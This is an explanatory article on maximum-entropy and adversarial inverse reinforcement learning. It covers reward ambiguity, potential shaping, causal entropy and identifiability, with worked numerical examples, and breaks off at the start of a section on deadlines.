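# Maximum-entropy and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: can they recover preferences that generalise?

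## Why does behaviour not reveal the reward behind it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent, such as a person, an animal or a program, wants from how it acts. The literature calls this agent the expert, whether or not it acts well. An IRL algorithm observes the expert and infers a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for what the expert wants more. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes some later uses. In a well-known one, engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Others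 have used IRL to try to predict taxi drivers' routes.

A reward inferred from an expert's behaviour might guide or predict behaviour in places where nobody watched the expert. But many rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one place lead to quite different behaviour in another. Brian Ziebart and colleagues published maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2008, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial IRL, or AIRL. The two methods narrow the choice among these rewards in different ways.

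### States, actions, rewards and values

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. The reward for a step may depend on the current state alone (a state-only reward), on the state and the action, or on the state, the action and the next state. This choice matters a good deal in IRL, though it usually makes little difference in ordinary reinforcement learning. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

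An example world has four states, S, A, B and G. The agent starts at S, where it can go left to A or right to B. From A, the only move leads to the goal G, where the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. At B, the episode ends with no reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value in a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. Going left from S brings the agent to G after two steps, so left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, while right is worth 0. The optimal policy therefore goes left and has a value of 0.81 at S. The advantage of an action is what the action is worth minus the policy's value in that state, so under the optimal policy left has an advantage of 0 and right has an advantage of −0.81.

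IRL reverses this process. The algorithm is given the MDP without its reward, along with the expert's policy or, more realistically, a record of the expert's states and actions. It searches for the reward that best explains the expert's behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's reward produces its behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the expert acts optimally. Many later methods, including maximum-entropy IRL, assume that it chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones.

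Inferring the reward can be more useful than copying the policy when the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the world so that left leads to B and right leads to A. A copied policy still goes left, into the dead end, but an agent that has the reward "1 at G" and learns how the new world works will go right. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued in 1998 that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it, while the reward still applies. If the new environment contains extra states, the reward may only need extending to cover them. This argument is convincing for the expert's true reward, but an IRL algorithm has only an inferred reward.

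### Many rewards for one behaviour

Suppose the agent gets a reward of a for being in A, g for being in G and b for being in B. Going left is then optimal exactly when 0.9a + 0.81g ≥ 0.9b, which simplifies to a + 0.9g ≥ b. An observer who sees an optimal agent go left learns only that this inequality holds. It could hold because the agent wants to reach G, because it likes being in A and doesn't care about G, or because it only wants to avoid B.

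Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and they described the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for a state-only reward, written as a list of numbers R. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹ turns rewards into values. Each line of the inequality covers one state and requires that the policy's action there lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those action a leads to. A whole region of possible rewards satisfies these linear constraints, so even perfect knowledge of the policy is not enough to identify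 the true reward.

The set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. Under this or any other constant reward, every behaviour is optimal, including the expert's. Amin and Singh point out that a constant reward also fits whatever the expert does in any further environment, so more data does not rule it out. An algorithm has to exclude constant rewards by assumption.

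Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh compare the rescaling to counting in cents instead of dollars, and they regard such ambiguity as superficial because it makes no difference to an optimal agent in any environment. Scale does affect behaviour if the expert is noisy, because larger differences in reward then make its choices more consistent. Adding a number is harmless only if it applies everywhere, forever. If we subtract 2 from the reward in each of the four states but leave the reward after the episode's end at zero, the agent does better to go right, because the episode is shorter that way. Claims that a method identifies a reward "up to a constant" therefore apply to the discounted, infinite-horizon setting, where the process never stops and the constant continues after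 the goal.

The ambiguity is more serious for states the expert never visits. In the example, an optimal expert never enters B. If a is 0 and g is 1, b can be anything up to 0.9, with no lower limit, so B might be mildly pleasant or catastrophic. The upper limit exists only because the expert could have gone to B but didn't. The reward of a state the expert could not reach has no limit in either direction. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the general version of both points in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They also show that a noisy expert who takes every action with some probability is more informative, because with enough data the observer sees its behaviour in every reachable state.

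### Potential shaping

The ambiguity that causes the most trouble for transfer to a changed world is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state. Then replace the reward r with

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. In words, one adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one. The optimal policy stays the same whatever Φ is. As Fu and colleagues restate the theorem, this is also the only class of changes that carries such a guarantee when one does not know the dynamics in advance (simple rescaling aside).

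Shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged because all but one of the terms it adds cancel along a path. On its first step, from state s₀ to s₁, the agent gains γΦ(s₁) and loses Φ(s₀). On its second step it loses Φ(s₁), discounted by γ, which exactly cancels the earlier gain. The same happens at every later step, so over a whole path only −Φ(s₀) remains, and that is the same for every path from the same starting point. (If the episode ends, the potential after the end has to be zero.) Designers can use shaping deliberately, because intermediate rewards can speed up learning.

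If A has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, moving from S to A adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and moving on from A subtracts 10 from it. Going left is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 = 0.81, and going right is still worth 0. We therefore cannot distinguish the shaped reward from the true one by observing an optimal expert in this world.

Each action here has one certain outcome, so an algorithm can store the shaped reward by state and action alone: 9 for going left at S, 0 for going right at S, −10 for moving on from A, and 1 at G. Skalse and colleagues note that this is possible for any potential shaping under deterministic dynamics. If the two actions at S then swap destinations, right is worth 0.81 and left 0 under the true reward. Under the stored reward, left is worth 9 and right is worth −8.19, which is the sum of 0 at S, −9 at A (−10 discounted) and 0.81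 at G (1 discounted twice).

| | True reward: left | True reward: right | Shaped reward: left | Shaped reward: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (left leads to A) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Swapped (right leads to A) | 0 | 0.81 | 9 | −8.19 |

An agent that optimises the shaped reward walks into the dead end, just as the copied policy did. The bonus of 9 was for arriving at A, but the algorithm assigned it to the action "left", where it remained after left stopped leading to A. If the algorithm had also recorded the next state, the bonus would have moved with A, and right would have been worth 0.81. More generally, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that one can always rewrite a reward that depends on the next state as a state-action reward, but the two are equivalent only under one particular set of dynamics.

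Any potential above 0.45 at A is enough to reverse the choice, so the potential need not be large. The optimal value function can serve as the potential, and its value at A is 0.9. The shaped reward is then the advantage, which is 0 for going left at S and −0.81 for going right. This reward penalises every departure from what the expert did, so it is no more likely to work after the swap than the expert's policy is.

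Skalse and Abate also show that recording the next state does not protect against a change in the discount factor. Let the potential at A be −10, so that arriving there subtracts 9 from the reward and leaving it adds 10. With γ at 0.9 the two cancel, because the 10 arrives one step later and is discounted to 9. If a new agent discounts at 0.5, left is worth −9 + 5 + 0.25 = −3.75 and the agent goes right, although by the true reward left is still better, at 0.25 against 0.

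### What it would mean for the reward to generalise

The swapped world has new dynamics, meaning that the effects of actions change while the states and the goal stay the same. Engineers face a milder form of this whenever they learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a physical machine, because the machine's dynamics never quite match the simulator's.

Unfamiliar states and new goals pose a separate problem. Suppose a door opens from B into a room that the expert could never enter. The expert's behaviour holds no information about that room, so its learned reward will depend on the algorithm's built-in tendencies. Or suppose the expert was heading for a charging point at G, and someone moves it. A reward for reaching G and a reward for reaching the charging point both explain the old behaviour perfectly. A learned reward could still produce the right behaviour after any rearrangement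 of the actions, yet be wrong about the room or the charging point.

A learned reward can also be used to predict what a person will choose in a new setting, as with the taxi drivers. The forecast has to match what the person does, including their mistakes, so the behavioural model has to carry over along with the reward. But a forecast can succeed even with the wrong reward if the new choices resemble the old ones.

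Treating the inferred reward as a preference requires further assumptions. Skalse and Abate list what IRL usually takes for granted: that a reward function can represent the agent's preferences, that its behaviour has the form of a policy, and that an MDP can model its environment. In the standard setting, rewards add up over time, are discounted at a fixed rate, and depend only on the current step. Such a reward cannot express an ordinary preference such as visiting A and B once each, unless the state also records where the person has been. An algorithm may also mistake people's errors for preferences. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone trying to find out what a person wants cannot accept a reward that misstates the person's intentions, but Skalse and Abate observe that an engineer who wants to imitate an expert's skill can, if it helps the imitation.

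Researchers usually test whether a reward generalises with a transfer test. They learn a reward in one environment, train a new policy on it in another, and score that policy by the true reward. Fu and colleagues, for example, trained an artificial expert on a known reward, hid that reward from the IRL algorithm, and then optimised the learned reward under significantly different dynamics. Comparing the two reward functions directly can mislead. Arora and Doshi explain that two rewards can have quite different numbers and the same optimal policy, while two nearly identical rewards can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree can also mislead, because one wrong action in the wrong place may ruin the task. Arora and Doshi therefore recommend comparing the policies' values under the true reward. The value lost relative to the best policy is the suboptimality.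 For the shaped reward in the swapped world, it is 0.81, which is all the value there was to gain.

A poor score does not always mean the learned reward is wrong, since the new policy may have trained badly. A policy trained on the true reward in the same new environment is a useful comparison. A good score is evidence only about the particular change the researchers made to the environment. The test also needs a true reward to score against. Researchers can easily supply one when the expert is a program, but they cannot when the expert is a person, so they generally have to check predictions against the person's further choices instead.

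## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning work?

Maximum-entropy IRL grew out of a method that aimed only to perform as well as the expert, not to find the expert's true reward.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature is a number that describes a state, such as whether a car has just crashed or whether it is in the middle lane. The reward of a state s is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the state's features and w lists the expert's unknown weights. The value of a policy π is then

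w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)].

The list μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. An imitator that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, even if nobody learns what that reward is. If the two lists are instead within a distance ε of each other and the weights have a total size of at most 1, the values differ by at most ε.

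The algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the list of policies. It repeats these steps until no choice of weights gives the expert a margin above ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. To follow a mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward, since their guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations.

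Matching the expert's feature averages also doesn't determine how the imitator should behave. Suppose three roads of one, two and three miles lead to a town, the only feature is miles driven, and the expert's trips average 1.5 miles. An imitator could split its trips evenly between the one-mile and two-mile roads, or take the one-mile road three times out of four and the three-mile road otherwise. Both match the expert's average, as does any blend of the two. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this problem arises whenever the expert is imperfect. Matching then requires a mixture of policies, many mixtures work, and the 2004 method gives no reason to prefer one.

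### The most random behaviour that matches

To choose among the distributions over paths that fit the data, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which they took from a 1957 paper by E. T. Jaynes. The principle is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some paths for reasons the data don't support. The entropy of a distribution P over paths ζ is −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely.

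If each action has one certain outcome, the problem is to maximise the entropy subject to two constraints. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the average feature counts must match the expert's:

Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃.

Here f_ζ lists how much of each feature path ζ contains, and f̃ is the expert's average. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and λ for the total probability, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

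−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + λ = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. The term θ·f_ζ has exactly the form of a path's total reward, so the multipliers that enforce the matching can serve as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.72 times as likely. This behavioural model was not an assumption at the outset. It follows from feature matching and the choice of maximum entropy.

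It remains to find θ. The log-probability of a path the expert took is θ·f_ζ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own average feature count. Averaged over the expert's paths, the gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

the expert's feature counts minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the two match, so the maximum-entropy distribution is also the one of this form that makes the expert's paths most likely. With certain outcomes the log-likelihood has no false peaks, and simply following the gradient finds the best fit.

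In the three-road example, θ is the reward per mile. If θ starts at 0, each road has a probability of one third and trips average 2 miles. The gradient is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Adding this to θ gives θ = −0.5 and an average of 1.68 miles, and the next step gives θ = −0.68 and an average of 1.58 miles. θ converges to −0.83, where the three roads have probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

### The algorithm

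Listing every path is rarely possible, since even 20 choices between two actions make over a million paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this with a backward and a forward pass through the states:

1. Choose starting weights θ and compute the reward of each state.
2. Work backwards from the end. Give each final state a Z of 1. At each earlier step, compute for every state s and action a the quantity Z(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(reward(s)) · Z(s′), summing over next states s′. Add these up over the actions to get Z(s), the combined weight of all paths that continue from s.
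3. Set the probability of each action to Z(s, a) / Z(s).
4. Work forwards from the starting state, using these probabilities and the dynamics to find how likely the agent is to be in each state at each step. Add up over steps to get the expected number of visits to each state.
5. Multiply the visits by the states' features to get the expected feature counts, subtract these from the expert's, and move θ a little way in the direction of the difference.
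6. Return to step 2 until the counts match.

The computation in each round grows with the number of possible transitions times the number of steps, which is far smaller than the number of paths. But the algorithm requires the dynamics to be known, because both passes use them.

### Three equally good paths

By 2008, some other models of a noisy expert already applied an exponential rule to each choice separately, making the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues show how these models differ from the maximum-entropy model using three routes with the same total reward. Routes 1 and 2 share their first road and then fork, while route 3 starts on a different road.

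Under the step-by-step rule, the two roads at the start are equally attractive, so each gets a probability of 1/2. One road then forks into routes 1 and 2, which get 1/4 each, while route 3 gets 1/2. Maximum entropy compares whole paths and gives each route 1/3. The step-by-step rule can also give the same three routes different probabilities on the return trip, because the forks come in a different order.

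The rule can even make the worst route the most likely. If routes 1 and 2 each have a reward 0.1 higher than route 3, the road they share gets 52.5% of the probability, so each of them gets about 26%, while route 3 gets 47.5%. Maximum entropy gives the better routes 34.4% each and route 3 31.1%. If the three routes were taken equally often, an IRL algorithm that assumed this rule would have to give routes 1 and 2 a higher reward than route 3 to explain it.

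Counting whole paths also gives odd predictions when a map records one road as two parallel lanes. The model counts two paths and predicts more traffic there, although the driver's real options are the same. Whether maximum entropy is better than the step-by-step rule therefore depends on what people treat as separate options. In the 2008 taxi study, maximum entropy predicted drivers' routes slightly better than the step-by-step rule.

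### Why the 2008 formula misleads under chance

The derivation above assumed that each action has one certain outcome. For worlds with chance, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probabilities of its random transitions:

P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z × (the product of the transition probabilities along ζ).

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" presents this formula as an approximation that holds if randomness in the environment has only a limited effect on behaviour. When randomness has a larger effect, the formula assigns too much probability to risky actions.

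Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or flip a coin for 2 or 0, so both options have an expected reward of 1. The sure path has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72. The gamble's winning path has a weight of ½e² ≈ 3.69 and its losing path ½e⁰ = 0.5, for a total of 4.19. The formula therefore gives the gamble a probability of 4.19 / (2.72 + 4.19), or about 61%. If the coin flip is instead for 10 or −8, which still averages 1, the probability rises above 99.9%.

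The distribution over paths is also impossible to achieve, because it gives the winning path a probability of 53% and an agent that always gambles wins only half the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the formula in effect lets the agent choose a lucky outcome in return for a reduction in reward equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Here the reduction is log 2, or 0.69, which is less than the prize. They describe a similar case in which a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a penalty of 100 otherwise. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the formula favours the shortcut, even though a safe road always has the higher expected reward.

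In IRL, this error distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an expert values the prize at 2, the sure reward at 1 and the losing outcome at 0. The gamble and the sure reward then have equal expected rewards, so the expert takes the gamble half the time. To fit that behaviour with the 2008 formula while holding the other two values fixed, an algorithm has to set the prize at only 1.49.

### Causal entropy and the soft-optimal policy

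Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which entropy the method maximises. An agent chooses whether to gamble before the coin lands, so its choice cannot depend on the result. Causal entropy respects this order. It adds up the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows at the time:

H = E[−Σ log π(a_t | s_t)].

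Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole path is its causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's random transitions. Maximising the entropy of the whole path therefore favours actions with unpredictable results. In the coin example, a policy that maximised expected reward plus this entropy would gamble 67% of the time, only because a coin flip is harder to predict than a sure thing. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes causal entropy as removing this "bonus entropy".

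The new problem is to maximise causal entropy while matching the expert's features under the known dynamics. Attaching multipliers θ to the features, as before, turns it into the problem of maximising

E[Σ γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t))], with r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a).

This is ordinary expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the policy that maximises it is the soft-optimal policy. (The 2010 paper leaves out the discount factor, which Gleave and Toyer include.)

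We can solve the problem backwards from the last step. There the policy only has to maximise Σ π(a | s)(r(s, a) − log π(a | s)) over the actions a. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, makes π(a | s) proportional to exp(r(s, a)). Putting this back into the sum gives a maximum of log Σ exp(r(s, a)), which is the soft value of being in state s at the last step. The step before is the same problem, with the expected soft value of the next state added to the reward. Repeating this gives the soft Bellman equations:

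Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

In the ordinary Bellman equations, which define the optimal policy in reinforcement learning, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) instead of the expression in the second line. The log of summed exponentials is a softened maximum. It is close to the largest value when one action is much better than the rest, and higher when several are about equally good. The probability of an action is the exponential of its soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). If the process never ends, an algorithm can apply the first two equations repeatedly until the values stop changing, which they always do when γ is below 1.

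These equations use a temperature of 1. For a general temperature β, the value is β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β) and the policy is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β) (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one. Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so we cannot infer the scale of the reward from behaviour unless we assume a temperature.

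In the coin example, the gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, the same as the sure reward, so each option has a 50% probability. The 2008 algorithm averages the exponentials of the rewards before taking the logarithm, which values the gamble at log(½e² + ½) = 1.43.

When every outcome is certain there is nothing to average, and the two methods are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The three routes show how the step-by-step probabilities produce the right result for whole paths. If each route is worth r, the fork between routes 1 and 2 has a soft value of log(eʳ + eʳ) = r + log 2. The shared road is therefore twice as likely as route 3, and each route ends up with 1/3. (This is exact only without discounting, which would shrink the log 2.)

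The learning algorithm hardly changes. It solves the soft Bellman equations with the current reward weights, runs the resulting policy forward to get its expected feature counts, and adjusts the weights by the difference between the expert's feature counts and the policy's.

The causal version also has a guarantee that the 2008 formula lacks when transitions are random. Suppose we score a forecast by its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the expert did. Ziebart and colleagues prove that when we know only the dynamics and the expert's feature expectations, the policy with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case loss. Along any path, this policy's log-probabilities add up to the path's reward minus the soft value of the starting state, plus a term from the random transitions that averages to zero. Its average loss is therefore the same for every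 expert with those feature expectations. Any other forecast has a higher average loss when the expert follows the maximum-entropy policy itself, so its worst case is worse. This is a strong reason to use the method for prediction, but the guarantee covers only the environment where the expert's features were measured.

Their 2010 experiment also used a single environment. They recorded five 100-step flights in a helicopter simulator, flown by a good hovering controller with noise added to its actions, and learned a cost function (a negative reward) from them. Measured by the true cost, the best controller for the learned cost did at least as well as the noisy flights, and often better. A rival method, which looks for a reward that makes the expert better than all alternatives by a margin, did poorly because no optimal flight matched the noisy ones. The result shows that the method can learn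 a useful cost function despite random errors in the demonstrations, in a simulator with known dynamics.

### Neural-network rewards and the cost of planning

A weighted sum of features works only if someone has chosen the right features. The likelihood view makes it possible to replace the sum with a neural network r_θ(s, a), where θ now stands for the network's parameters. Gleave and Toyer derive the gradient, which for a finite table of states and actions is

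Σ (expert's visits to (s, a) − policy's expected visits to (s, a)) × ∇r_θ(s, a),

with later visits discounted. The network's parameters change so as to raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the current policy and lower it where the expert goes less. Standard neural-network training can then pass these errors back through the layers. A 2015 method called Maximum Entropy Deep IRL was one of the first of this kind, and it learned rewards in grid worlds from pixels. Gleave and Toyer note that a non-linear reward loses the original justification from feature matching, although it seems to work well in practice.

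A flexible reward network makes it easier to fit the expert's behaviour without finding out what the expert wants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the expert's policy gives every action some probability, it can always be fitted by a reward equal to β times the logarithm of the policy's own action probabilities. Under this reward, all soft values are zero and the expert's policy is soft-optimal. A sufficiently flexible network could learn this reward, which encodes the expert's habits.

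Updating the reward usually changes the soft-optimal policy, so the algorithm has to solve the control problem again before the next update. This is manageable when the states fit in a small table. A robot with continuous movements would need a full round of reinforcement learning for each update, which Gleave and Toyer call "extremely expensive". Guided cost learning, a later method, keeps an approximate policy and improves it by only a few steps after each update. It corrects for the approximation by weighting each sampled path by the exponential of its reward, divided by its probability under the approximate policy. It doesn't require known dynamics, but it uses the 2008 path formula, so its justification holds only where each action has only one possible outcome.

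### Maximum likelihood, min-max and the amount of data

There is another way to state the problem, as a contest between a reward and a policy. For each candidate reward, find the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy bonus, and measure by how much it beats the expert's recorded behaviour. Then choose the reward that makes this gap smallest:

min over r, max over π: (value of π under r) + β × (entropy of π) − (value of the expert's recorded behaviour under r).

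Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (May 2026) call this min-max IRL and note that maximum-causal-entropy IRL is based on it. They prove that min-max IRL is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the data are unlimited. With a finite number of recorded paths, the two are still equivalent if outcomes are certain, but if outcomes are random, they differ by a term that reflects the expert's luck.

Suppose an expert faces the coin gamble 100 times, takes it 50 times, and happens to win 30 of those. We know that the sure reward is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and we want to infer the value of the prize. Maximum likelihood fits the choices. An even split means that the gamble is worth as much as the sure reward, so the prize is worth 2. Min-max IRL matches the number of wins, and an expected 30 wins requires gambling 60 times. Its estimate of the prize is therefore 2.81, because the expert's good luck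 is treated as a stronger preference for the gamble. With more data, the luck averages out and the two estimates converge.

Maximum likelihood makes better use of the data here, but it can be harder to compute. Min-max IRL is always convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that maximum likelihood is not always convex when outcomes are random. They construct a two-step example with one recorded path in which two settings of the reward have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, while the setting halfway between them has a loss of 1.64. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both efficient to run and as accurate as the data allow when outcomes are random.

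The main result concerns how quickly min-max IRL learns from n recorded paths when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the error in behaviour. It is zero when the learned policy produces the same distribution of paths as the expert and grows as the two differ. The excess of this divergence over what the best available weights would leave shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as 1/√n. Four times as many paths therefore cut the bound on the excess to about a quarter, rather than a half. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, so the error itself falls as 1/√n. When outcomes are certain and the expert is soft-optimal for some weights, no method can improve on this rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

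The theorem does not require the expert to visit every state, or even to be soft-optimal. If the expert is not soft-optimal, the weights converge to those that best imitate it, which may not describe what it wants. The theorem also scales the error in each direction of the weights by how much that direction affects behaviour in the training environment, so a feature that hardly matters there can keep a badly wrong weight for a long time, even though it might matter a great deal elsewhere.

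The rate alone also does not favour IRL over direct imitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that imitation achieves the same rate if the expert's policy has a similarly simple form. IRL's advantage in the training environment therefore depends on whether the expert's reward is simpler to describe than its policy. Their results are theoretical, and they call for experiments to test how far the results hold in practice.

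### What a perfect fit leaves open

The maximum-entropy principle settles which distribution of behaviour to fit. It does not settle which reward produced that behaviour. In the four-state world from earlier, an optimal expert who went left, through A to G, instead of right to B revealed only an inequality between the rewards of those states, a + 0.9g ≥ b. Now suppose that the expert is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, and that we see it go left 90% of the time. The log-odds of its choice equal the difference between the two actions' values, so

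0.9a + 0.81g − 0.9b = log 9 ≈ 2.20.

The noise turns an inequality into an equation, which narrows the possible rewards, but the equation still has three unknowns. It holds if G is worth 2.71 and the other states nothing, if A alone is worth 2.44, or if B alone is worth −2.44. All three rewards give the expert's paths the same probabilities, so more recordings of the same choice cannot separate them. The 1/n rate for the weights assumes that different weights lead to different behaviour, so here it applies only to the combination on the left of the equation. In larger problems, potential shaping is one of the reward changes we cannot detect even when we know the soft-optimal behaviour perfectly.

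Recent work still treats the reward as secondary to the behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the method to models of very large populations of agents. It first selects the policy with the highest causal entropy and recovers a reward only implicitly, through feature matching. In the small world, details such as the starting weights or a penalty on large weights would determine which of the three rewards is recovered. If someone closed the road from A to G, an agent with the second reward would still head for A, while an agent with the first would have no reason to go there.

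## What can be learned from an expert seen in one environment?

Suppose we have watched a soft-optimal expert for so long that we know how often it takes each action in every state. We also know the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits this information. Their Theorem 1 applies to any policy π that gives every action some probability. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is its soft value function:

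r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s),

where β is the temperature, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state.

Adding the discounted future value γE[v(s′)] to this reward gives the value of action a, Q(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft value of the state is β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), which equals v(s) + β log Σ π(a | s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the last term is zero and the soft value is v(s). The soft-optimal policy is exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/β), which equals π(a | s). Conversely, any reward that makes π soft-optimal has some soft value function, and rearranging the same equations puts that reward in the form above, so the formula covers all the rewards that fit.

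We can learn nothing about v from the expert's behaviour. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The n numbers left free are the values v(s), one per state. One of them doesn't matter, since adding a number c to v in every state only adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. The other n − 1 can matter a great deal when the environment changes.

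The formula also shows that the ambiguity is a form of potential shaping, with −v as the potential. Every reward that fits the expert's behaviour is a shaped version of β log π, which depends only on how likely the expert is to take each action. Knowing the temperature β fixes the scale of these rewards. Researchers often set β to 1, which amounts to choosing the unit of reward.

### Two rewards for one policy

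Suppose a world has two states, 0 and 1, and the expert can either stay in its current state or switch to the other. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert prefers state 1. It switches out of state 0 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 1 with probability 0.8. There are four unknown rewards, one for each action in each state, but only two observed probabilities, so two degrees of freedom remain.

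If v is 0 in both states, the rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities. If v is 0 in state 0 and 10 in state 1, the formula subtracts 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the reward for each action that leads to state 1 and adds 10 to the reward for each action taken in state 1.

| | Expert's probability | Reward for v = (0, 0) | Reward for v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
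| State 0, switch | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| State 1, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| State 1, switch | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 |

Both rewards produce the expert's policy exactly, even though the second heavily penalises the move that the expert usually makes from state 0. That move leads to state 1, which is worth 10, or 9 after discounting, so switching is worth −9.22 + 9 = −0.22, while staying is worth −1.61. In state 1, staying is worth 0.78 + 9 = 9.78 and switching is worth 8.39. Subtracting the state's value of 10 gives −0.22 and −1.61 again. The exponentials of these numbers are 0.8 and 0.2, which are the expert's action probabilities.

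Now suppose we swap the effects of the two actions, so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it where it is. Under the first reward, the agent still chooses "switch" 80% of the time in state 0. Under the second, it almost always chooses "stay", moves to state 1, and then keeps choosing "switch" there to collect 8.39 at every step. We could not have predicted which of these would happen from data collected in the original world, however much of it we had.

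Cao and colleagues saw the same thing in a larger simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They ran their algorithm from six random starting points. The learned rewards reproduced the expert's action probabilities to within roughly one part in a thousand but did not match the true reward. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because the algorithm was given the exact policy and dynamics.

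### What a deadline adds

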